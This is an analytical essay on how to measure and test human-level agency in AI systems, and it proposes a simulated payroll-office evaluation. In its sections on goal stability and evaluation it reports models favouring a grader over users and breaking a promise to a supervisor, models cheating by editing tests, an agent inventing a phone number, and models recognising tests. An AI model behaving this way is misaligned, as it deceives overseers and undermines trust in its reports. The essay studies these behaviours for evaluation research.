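Benchmarks of proactive help test that selectiveness directly. In *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu and colleagues showed models a stream of events on a user's computer and scored whether they offered help at the moments when people wanted it. Two numbers matter. Recall is the share of wanted moments at which the model offered something, and precision is the share of its offers that people accepted. The F1 score combines them:

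$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4o had a recall of 98% and a precision of 48%, for an F1 of about 65%. A small model that Lu and colleagues trained for the task did slightly better, with perfect recall, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66%. Both models missed little, but about half of what each offered was unwelcome.

An office would be much harder, because most of what passes through it needs no action. Suppose 1,000 payroll entries a month contain five real errors. A system that catches all five but also flags 1% of the correct entries raises about 15 alarms, a third of them real. If it flags 10% of the correct entries, it raises about 105, and only one in 21 is real. At that rate the finance director would stop reading the alarms, and the system would be no more useful than one that flagged nothing.

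*Beyond Reactivity* (2025), by Pasternak and colleagues, comes closer to the payroll clerk's case. Its benchmark, PROBE, requires a model to search a user's documents for a problem nobody has mentioned, identify its cause, and carry out a suitable fix. The best models of summer 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed all three steps about 40% of the time. But a model taking this test already has the information that there is a problem to find, which the clerk had to work out alone.

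### How much work would be left

Suppose a system did every assigned task well and never found one for itself. How much of people's working time would it save? Let $f$ be the share of that time that goes on finding tasks, ranking them and knowing when to ask, all of which stays with people. Let $c$ be the time that people spend specifying and checking each hour of assigned work they hand over. The share of working time saved is then

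$$(1-f)(1-c)$$

Sehwag gave Human Resources Director the example of a half-hour task that takes ten minutes with an agent's help, which would make $c$ one third. If people spend a quarter of their time finding and ranking work, the saving is 0.75 × 0.67, or half. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Time spent finding and ranking work ($f$) | Saving if $c$ is 10% | Saving if $c$ is 33% | Saving if $c$ is 50% |
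|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 60% | 45% |
| 25% | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| 40% | 54% | 40% | 30% |

A system weak in initiative could plausibly save between a third and four-fifths of the hours in knowledge work. The inputs are guesses, and a much narrower range would also rest on guesses. In this table, the time people spend specifying and checking work matters more than the time they spend finding it. Specifying and checking should take less time as models become more reliable, even if the models never take any initiative.

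The value of $f$ will also change over time. Ho points out that when AI takes over one part of a job, the bottleneck moves to another. If Claude could write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff can, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. People will spend more of the day deciding what to do next as AI takes over their assigned tasks. A better estimate of $f$ would start from a list of the tasks in a job. Epoch AI has made one for AI research, with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Recording how many hours people spend on each task, and who decided that it needed doing, would give a measured value of $f$ for at least one occupation.

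The knowledge-work milestone, however, counts jobs rather than hours. A system without initiative can't fully do the job of a clerk who spends 95% of the week on routine processing and 5% noticing what is wrong with it. If most jobs are like that, AI can't match the people who hold them until it has at least a little initiative, however many hours it saves. Even *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), which considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, uses a definition limited to tasks on a computer and notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

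Employers can, however, reorganize jobs so that fewer people need to notice problems. The payroll department gave nine people's tasks to a model and kept one manager to watch for problems. That work had taken up 5% of each of ten jobs, and it became half of the manager's job. Whether most work can be reorganized this way depends on how well noticing problems can be separated from routine processing. The clerk spotted the overtime discrepancy while doing the payroll, and a manager who no longer handles the figures may never see one like it.

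## Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

A company that replaces all its staff with AI, except one manager who notices problems, still has to trust the AI to stick to its goal. Soares's argument implies that AI systems will do this more consistently as they become more capable, because a system that lost track of its goal could not reliably finish long, hard tasks. If so, this component of agency needs no separate forecast. But if very capable systems still drift between goals, human-level agency could come well after the knowledge-work milestone, because it requires all four components. Consistency might also depend mainly on what developers reward in training, in which case a model's size and test scores would be poor predictors of it.

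Researchers have tried to measure consistency, but they define it in quite different ways.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, that we are justified in saying something has a goal when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), puts a number on how much it helps. A researcher calculates it in three steps:

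1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal.
2. For every level of success the system could achieve, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it on average. Each of these predictions assumes the goal and a certain level of competence, and nothing more.
3. Find the prediction that best fits what the system actually does, and compare it with guessing at random.

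In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat{\pi}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \hat{\pi}(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\hat{\pi}$ is one of the predictions from step 2, $D$ is a decision, $o_D$ is what the system observes before making it, and $n_D$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over what the system does.

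The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese.

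A score of 0.19 could have two causes. One mouse might always want the cheese but smell it on the wrong side a fifth of the time. Another might always smell it on the correct side but wander at random on 40% of its trips. A researcher who recorded only where the cheese was would give both mice 0.19. If the researcher also recorded where each mouse smelled the cheese, the first would score 0.69, because it always goes to the side where it smells cheese. MEG can distinguish poor senses from weak goals, but only if the researcher knows what the system perceived.

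The score also depends on the task. MacDermott and colleagues tested simple programs in a small grid world with a cliff, and the score fell as they made a program's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the program still behaved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the program is pursuing the goal. Tasks with more decisions allow higher scores, so a stronger model that scores higher on a longer task is not necessarily pursuing its goal more consistently.

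According to one of their theorems, a system that can affect next week only through tomorrow's state must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. A short trial can therefore count against a long-term aim but cannot establish one, since the system might have goals only for tomorrow.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it writes. Calculating MEG may also be impractical for large systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a hidden goal, but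 it matters less to an employer who has already chosen correct pay as the variable and wants to know how closely the system's behaviour follows it.

### Taking skill out of the score

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like this mix goal-directedness with capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities it has towards a given goal:

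$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result with full use of its skills} - \text{result of acting at random}}$$

A model that performs as well as its skills allow scores 1, even if its skills are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose two models each have to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower they can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. The first model can measure accurately enough to average 17 cm, but it measures carelessly and averages 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. The second model can average at most 15.8 cm because it measures less accurately, but it reaches that average and scores 1. The second model scores higher because it makes fuller use of its ability, even though its towers are shorter.

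To estimate what full use would achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always picked the two blocks it believed were tallest. The four main tasks were:

- Information gathering: build the tallest two-block tower, measuring the blocks as often as necessary because each reading is off by about 10%.
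- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose such a division and build it, although a fifth of actions go wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

None of the eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appeared fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined tasks, though the best two came close enough to leave some doubt. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

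Skill and goal-directedness were not strongly related. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the goal-directedness score reflects something general about each model. The two highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also the newest, so goal-directedness may have been improving across generations, but eight models are too few to establish a trend.

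A low-scoring model may be consistently pursuing a different goal. For example, developers may have trained it to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could explain why it measures each block only once. The experiment also excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, yet these models account for most of the recent growth in time horizons.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a single agent and found that changing its environment without making it harder did not disrupt the agent's pursuit of its goal, but greater difficulty and irrelevant objects that looked like goals did. Such distractions would matter more in an office, where a model investigating overtime will come across many other things that look like problems to solve.

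### Consistent error and random error

According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Everitt and colleagues' score comes close to measuring that fraction. Better results don't prove greater consistency, because if a model's total capability doubled while the fraction fell from 80% to 60%, its effective capability would still rise by 50%.

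Sohl-Dickstein is also one of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which looks at what happens when models fail. It divides error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct overtime payment is £100. A model that always answers £90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers £90 half the time and £110 half the time is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100. Its total error is the same as the first model's, but its error-incoherence is 1.

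Hägele and colleagues usually gave each model at least 30 attempts at every question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. In every setting, the random share of error was larger on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a larger random share of error than the shorter half, although its accuracy was about the same.

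The results for model size were less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, randomness accounted for a smaller share of error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues call their result on length the most robust and the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent". They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

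Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

RobertM (2026) replies in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the random share of error is weak evidence of whether a system has goals. If the right answer is £100, a model that answers £99 or £101 has the same error-incoherence, 1, as a model that answers £90 or £110, but its squared error is a hundredth as large. A rock has no goals but is perfectly coherent, because it always does the same thing. A commenter on the post pointed out that randomness can also serve a goal, since the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to be unpredictable.

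One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism, writing that the team had measured only whether errors repeat across attempts and that the word "coherence" had suggested much more. The later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, contribute to error-incoherence.

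*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on length. For many questions, only one or two answers may look plausible after a short chain of reasoning, but several can after a long one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Another commenter defended the paper's reasoning, arguing that a system that was very good at pursuing goals in general, but had acquired a wrong one, should fail the same way each time, so random failures are some evidence that it has no such goal. This argument is reasonable for situations like the ones tested, but weaker for a goal that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances, because ordinary questions would not reveal it.

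Error-incoherence is more relevant to persistence than to goal stability. A clerk who makes a different mistake in every payroll may want correct pay as much as anyone, but won't get through seven weeks without a way to catch the mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of 32 answers had about 1/32 the variance of a single answer. A payroll system can use this method to check a calculation, but not to correct an action that can't be undone, such as sending a letter to the finance director. It has to catch mistakes in those actions beforehand.

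The findings are also consistent with METR's time horizons. Horizons grow when models fail less often, whereas error-incoherence measures how random the remaining failures are. Both could rise if systematic mistakes fell faster than random ones.

### Siding with the grader

A consistent system may still be pursuing something other than its assigned goal. A model may do what its developers want because they want it or because a grader rewards it, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the developers and the grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues separated these two motives by changing what models believed.

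Researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders liked, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then used the marks its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

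Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. The results of contests between the other three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents' contents.

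A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. The documents set the grader's preference against the leadership's, with one wanting the task finished at any cost and the other wanting honesty. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
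|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a rough measure of the change. If we treat the two copies of each version as one system that encounters both kinds of grader equally often, the early version does what the grader rewards 58% of the time and scores 0.01. The late version does so 89% of the time and scores 0.35, about half the maximum of 0.69. The leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version would get the same score for defying the leadership. The better evidence that it was following the grader is its written reasoning, which was often about what the grader would reward.

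One could call this a gain in goal stability, because a single aim explains more of the late version's behaviour. But an employer who wanted honesty would see a loss, because the late version kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief and 13% under the other. Its honesty depended on what it believed would earn a high score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek reward in programming but not in conversation.

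The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and vigji tried to find the same effect in an open model but failed. However, Højmark and colleagues found supporting evidence in two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On one measure of style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Each comparison was with the same model before that training, so a difference in size can't explain the change.

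### Agents with nothing to do

All of these experiments give the model a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) instead told six leading models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles each time, with a memory it could write to and a way to message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the scaffold restarted the model with its own notes.

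Every agent found something to do, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent carried out a project. In four, it ran experiments on itself, such as trying to predict its own next action, which it got wrong. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent, and wrote a program to test it. It spent the last cycle reasoning through the code, looking for bugs. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

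GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs. Some of this consistency may come from Szeider's settings, which kept the randomness of the models' word choices very low. But Grok 4 was set to the lowest possible randomness and varied the most, so the settings can't be the whole explanation. The pattern also doesn't follow capability in any obvious way. The two OpenAI models behaved alike although they differed in capability, which suggests that their training mattered more.

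The agents showed some initiative, but their situation made it easy. Their instructions described them as built for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have come close to disobeying. Nothing in their surroundings needed attention. The payroll clerk, by contrast, had to notice one discrepancy among thousands of correct figures and decide that it mattered more than other work. An agent that can always think of a project might be worse at this if it prioritizes its own ideas over the firm's problems.

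### How the results fit together

The studies measure different components of agency, so some apparent conflicts between them disappear on a closer look.

| | What counts as consistent | Relationship with capability or training | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal predicts behaviour well | Not tested on language models | Goal stability |
| Everitt and colleagues | Using known skills fully in a larger task | No strong link with skill | Persistence, some goal stability |
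| Hägele and colleagues | Making the same errors on every attempt | Falls with task length, mixed for model size | Persistence |
| Højmark and colleagues | Following the same authority when beliefs change | Siding with the grader increases during training | Goal stability, some judgement |
| Szeider | Choosing the same kind of activity on every run | No obvious link with capability | Initiative |

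The promise experiment still conflicts with the view of Hägele and colleagues, who expect failures to become more random as tasks get longer. In the experiment, failures became more uniform as training continued. Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance. If a broken promise counts as 1 and a kept one as 0, with 0 as the right answer, a model that breaks a fraction $p$ of its promises has an error of $p$, a squared bias of $p^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The random share of its error is therefore $1-p$. Among copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, this share fell from 60% in the early version to 13% in the late one.

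The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. Hägele and colleagues used questions with a known right answer, which a grader would also reward. A model pursuing correct answers and one pursuing a high score would respond the same way, so a change from one goal to the other would not affect the results. Højmark and colleagues designed tasks in which the two goals conflicted. A future system could easily show both patterns, making random mistakes on long tasks while consistently preferring whatever it expects to score well.

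Soares's argument seems partly right. Growing time horizons show that models have become better at keeping to a goal while they work, at least in software. But training seems to determine what the goal is and whether it stays the same when the task, the grader or the supervision changes. Systems could therefore become very capable well before they consistently pursue an employer's aims, if developers keep rewarding results that only look right to a grader. They could also become more consistent quickly, without any gain in intelligence, if developers found a way to reward the aim itself.

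## How to test for human-level agency

To find out whether an AI system has human-level agency, evaluators have to give it a job and watch it for months, because its aims can shift when its grader or supervision changes, and most of what a payroll clerk does well takes weeks to become visible. Under the working definition, the system must match the median person in a job with a broad brief on all four components. Researchers have already published good methods for most parts of such a test, and evaluators could combine them.

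### Three months in a simulated office

Suppose the job is in a simulated company with 100 branches. Software plays the staff, who send emails, miss deadlines and file timesheets. Each candidate, human or AI, gets the same brief, which is to look after the payroll and move the branches onto a new payroll system. The placement covers 12 working weeks. A member of the test team plays the manager and gives each candidate an hour of normal supervision a week.

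Building such a company is feasible. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) describes a generator that creates a company's employees, projects and six months of events, then writes the matching emails, files and records. The generator works out the right outcome of each task from the company's rules. The grader mainly compares the workspace before and after the agent's work, so an agent gains little by claiming to have sent an email that nobody received. Two teams of evaluators could use the same generator to create different companies and run the same test without sharing any answers.

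The branch project tests persistence with setbacks on fixed dates. For example, a supplier closes in week three, and the obvious repair to the holiday records fails at month-end. The candidate's score is the number of branches that have moved, come through a month-end and still pay people correctly in week 12. The project is too big for anyone to finish, which leaves room to score above the human median. A fast system will do well even if it is not unusually persistent. Having to wait for month-end reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

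### Finding work, and leaving the rest alone

To test initiative, the designers plant 20 problems and opportunities that nobody mentions and that don't block anything. For example, one branch's overtime figures don't match its timesheets, and the company has failed to claim a tax allowance. The designers also plant decoys, such as an odd-looking bonus that the finance director approved.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark is the closest published example. An agent reads one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files, lists the work the employee still has to do, and then does it. The benchmark scores finding the work separately from doing it, which is sensible because the two skills only partly overlap. Across 17 models, the share of listed tasks that were genuine correlated at only 0.27 with the quality of the work. However, the tasks were requests that colleagues had already made, so the agent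 had to recognise a request rather than notice an unreported problem.

The benchmark also shows how easily evaluators can mistake more action for better action. In each run, Grok 4.7 treated as open about 68 requests that someone had already dealt with. It still came fourth of the 17 models on the overall score, because the graded tasks didn't penalize redundant work. An office test should deduct points for false alarms, perhaps a quarter of a point each. If the median person finds 12 of the planted problems and raises eight false alarms, the human score is 12 − 2 = 10. A system could score 4 by finding four problems and raising no false alarms, or by finding 17 and raising 52. Evaluators should publish both counts, since the first system needs to find more problems and the second needs to raise fewer false alarms.

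Markers need some discretion too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) warns against assuming that an alert was wrong because someone dismissed it. A candidate may also find a real problem that the designers didn't plant. Two markers, working separately and without knowing whether the candidate is human, could judge whether a manager would have wanted to hear about each unplanned item.

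### Changing the pressure and the details

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal stability by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stakeholders then sent emails pressing it to pursue profit, but did not instruct it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to suitable companies. If that share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction, as when an agent is instructed to pursue profit temporarily and afterwards fails to sell its high-emission shares.

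The four models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores, but two findings matter for test design. With plainly worded instructions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift significantly. Evaluators therefore need to keep the wording constant and test more than one goal.

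In the payroll office, the goal is correct pay. For six of the 12 weeks, colleagues praise speed, a dashboard counts closed queries, and emails about an unrelated reorganisation fill the inbox. Half the candidates face this pressure in the first six weeks and half in the last six, so that evaluators don't confuse drift with learning. The result is 1 minus the drift from the goal. A candidate that neglected correct pay throughout would show no drift, so the result should count only if the candidate did reasonably well in the quiet weeks. Once during the test, the finance director, who has the authority, changes a priority. Candidates lose marks for ignoring this change, because goal stability doesn't mean refusing legitimate instructions.

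*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of how to test judgement. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and to refuse or ask in the other. An agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability $q$ gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The models' ability to recognise when not to act was largely independent of their skill at the tasks.

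Liu and colleagues check what an agent did as well as what it said, because some agents act first and decline afterwards. An agent told to cancel a flight and rebook may cancel it, find no suitable seat, and only then tell the customer, who now has no flight.

The office could contain 50 such pairs, with weeks between the two halves and different names in each. Depending on the case, the right response would be to act, decline, stop work already under way, or ask. In one pair, a correction would cut people's pay. In one half, the director's written approval covers those people, so the candidate should make the correction. In the other half, the approval covers a different branch, so the candidate should ask.

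A vague question shouldn't earn full marks. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a good request names the missing information, or states exactly what the agent is about to do and what will change. A language model is accurate enough for a first pass at marking these requests, but people should mark any case that could change the verdict. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) took cases in which an agent had not acted, used a language model to sort them into asking, deferring and refusing, then had people label 100 of them blind. The model agreed with them on 45 of the 51 cases they called asking.

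### Whom to hire for comparison

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits tests of general cognitive ability, but the agency milestone concerns people who hold a particular kind of job. For each job, evaluators could randomly select 20 people whom ordinary employers have hired for similar work. Recruiting only the best would set the standard above the working definition, and recruiting whoever was cheap and available might set it too low.

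*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists small convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty among the common faults in published comparisons. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is a better template because it requires reports to give the number of participants, a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

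Even a group of 20 people would leave considerable uncertainty about the median. The 95% confidence interval runs from the sixth-ranked person's score to the fifteenth's, a range that covers about the middle half of the group. If a system scored close to the median, testers would need a larger group to tell whether it was above or below.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count people who give up. METR ignores failed attempts because its contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. But in a three-month test of persistence, giving up is part of what evaluators want to measure, so everyone who starts should count, except those who leave for reasons listed in advance, such as illness.

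Test designers must also decide whether the people being compared with the system may use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had two people attempt each task under conditions close to its agent's, with a flexible four-hour limit, and let them use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Many people now work this way, but allowing it raises the human standard with every new model. The main comparison should be with people working without AI agents. Adding a second group that uses AI would help an employer decide what to buy, but it would not show whether the system matches a person.

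### Keeping the conditions equal

People and AI systems should get the same documents, software, permissions and company spending limit, and the same one hour of management each week. The instructions must not suggest that asking for help lowers the score.

The wording of a test's instructions may affect how an agent behaves. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They told the agent that they would judge it partly on whether it made avoidable requests for human input. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one, although it had asked for help with other details. The researchers suspect that their framing encouraged it to make up the number.

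The same trial provides a good way to count human interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of the five necessary, and the agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it already had. In the office test, evaluators should separate help that any employee would need, repairs to the test's own equipment, and rescues. They should count rescues for people as well as agents, and give neither credit for work that a rescuer did. Publishing the full logs would let other researchers dispute these classifications.

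Running costs need a limit too. The agent that built the app spent about $25 building and submitting it and about $975 checking whether Apple had reviewed it. A reasonable cap is what a person would earn, which is £19,200 for 480 hours at £40 an hour.

Developers must finish the scaffold before the test. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then measures the model on a separate set. Developers could likewise adjust the scaffold in a practice office, then leave the system alone for 12 weeks. A second placement in a job they learn about only when it starts, such as purchasing for a warehouse, would show whether the scaffold works in a new job without being rebuilt.

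It also helps to know which part of the system exercises judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models recognised that a failing source's results were useless 97–100% of the time, yet kept searching it. The surrounding software had to enforce the decision to stop before all the models acted on their own judgement. A general rule like this can count as part of the system, but a rule written for one particular task, such as payroll, should not.

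The system can keep its memory while its scaffold is frozen, since people learn on the job too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that retains memories changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. A pass therefore applies only to a system that starts fresh and works for three months. Evaluators should give the result an expiry date and test again after longer use.

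### Turning four results into a verdict

Each score is the system's result divided by the median person's, so 1 means human level. The figures in this table are invented.

| Component | What evaluators count | Median person | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Branches moved and paying correctly | 20 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Initiative | Problems found, minus a quarter point per false alarm | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
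| Goal stability | 1 minus drift | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Judgement | Pairs with both halves right, out of 50 | 40 | 28 | 0.7 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the usual ways of combining scores as one family. For four scores $s_1$ to $s_4$, the combined score is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + s_3^{\,p} + s_4^{\,p}}{4}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, here 0.83. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, which is 0.75. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.4.

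The system falls short under all three rules. If its developers improve only its persistence, the mean reaches 1 at 42 branches, when the persistence score is 2.1. At 90 branches the score is 4.5 and the geometric mean also passes 1. The minimum is still 0.4, because the system has not improved at noticing errors in people's overtime. Evaluators using different rules could therefore announce the milestone years apart even if they agreed on every measurement.

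The choice of mean also has large effects on real scores. Fourati applied the family of means to a published test of ten cognitive abilities, on which GPT-5 scored 58% by the ordinary mean and 16% by the geometric mean. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The minimum of the four scores fits the working definition best, because a system has to match people on all four components. Speed in moving branches shouldn't make up for poor judgement about whose pay to cut. Fourati objects that the minimum is too sparse to be practical, because it changes only when the weakest score changes, and prefers an average over a range of $p$. That average would track progress better, but it would still let strengths offset weaknesses. Publishing all four scores along with the minimum answers the objection, because readers can see progress on every component and use the minimum to judge whether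 the system has reached the milestone.

The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system exactly matched the median on all four components, each measured score would be equally likely to land above or below 1. If the errors were independent, all four would land above 1 only one time in 16. A fairer rule would allow scores below 1, but only within a margin of error agreed beforehand. The margin has to be small, or an imprecise test would be easy to pass.

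Even among employees, only one in 16 would be above the median on all four abilities if the abilities were unrelated. Evaluators should therefore also publish each participant's lowest score. If the typical employee's lowest score were 0.7, a system with a minimum of 0.7 would be as well rounded as that employee, though it would not meet the strict standard. The invented system's minimum of 0.4 would fall short of both standards.

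Two teams with separate offices and participants agree if both pass the system, or if both fail it on the same component. If they disagree, the four scores show where to look for the cause.

### How the result could mislead

Developers will train on anything that resembles the test. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used for training. A system that has learned the test rather than the job should score much higher in the kind of office its developers trained it on than in a job they did not know would be tested. Scores of 1.2 in payroll and 0.5 in purchasing would be strong evidence of this, as long as people found the two jobs about equally hard. Generating new offices prevents a system from memorising answers, but not from learning that every office contains 20 planted problems, so the number and type of problems should vary.

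Models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

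Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that success demonstrates a capability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. This reasoning holds for persistence but is less convincing for goal stability and judgement, since a system might behave well only while it expects a grade. It fails for initiative, because a system that suspects hidden problems has effectively been assigned to find them. Evaluators could tell both people and systems that they are on a trial placement with a review at the end, without mentioning planted problems. They could then compare the test logs with records of the same system in ordinary use. If the system checks old timesheets every day in the test but never for customers, its initiative score is too high.

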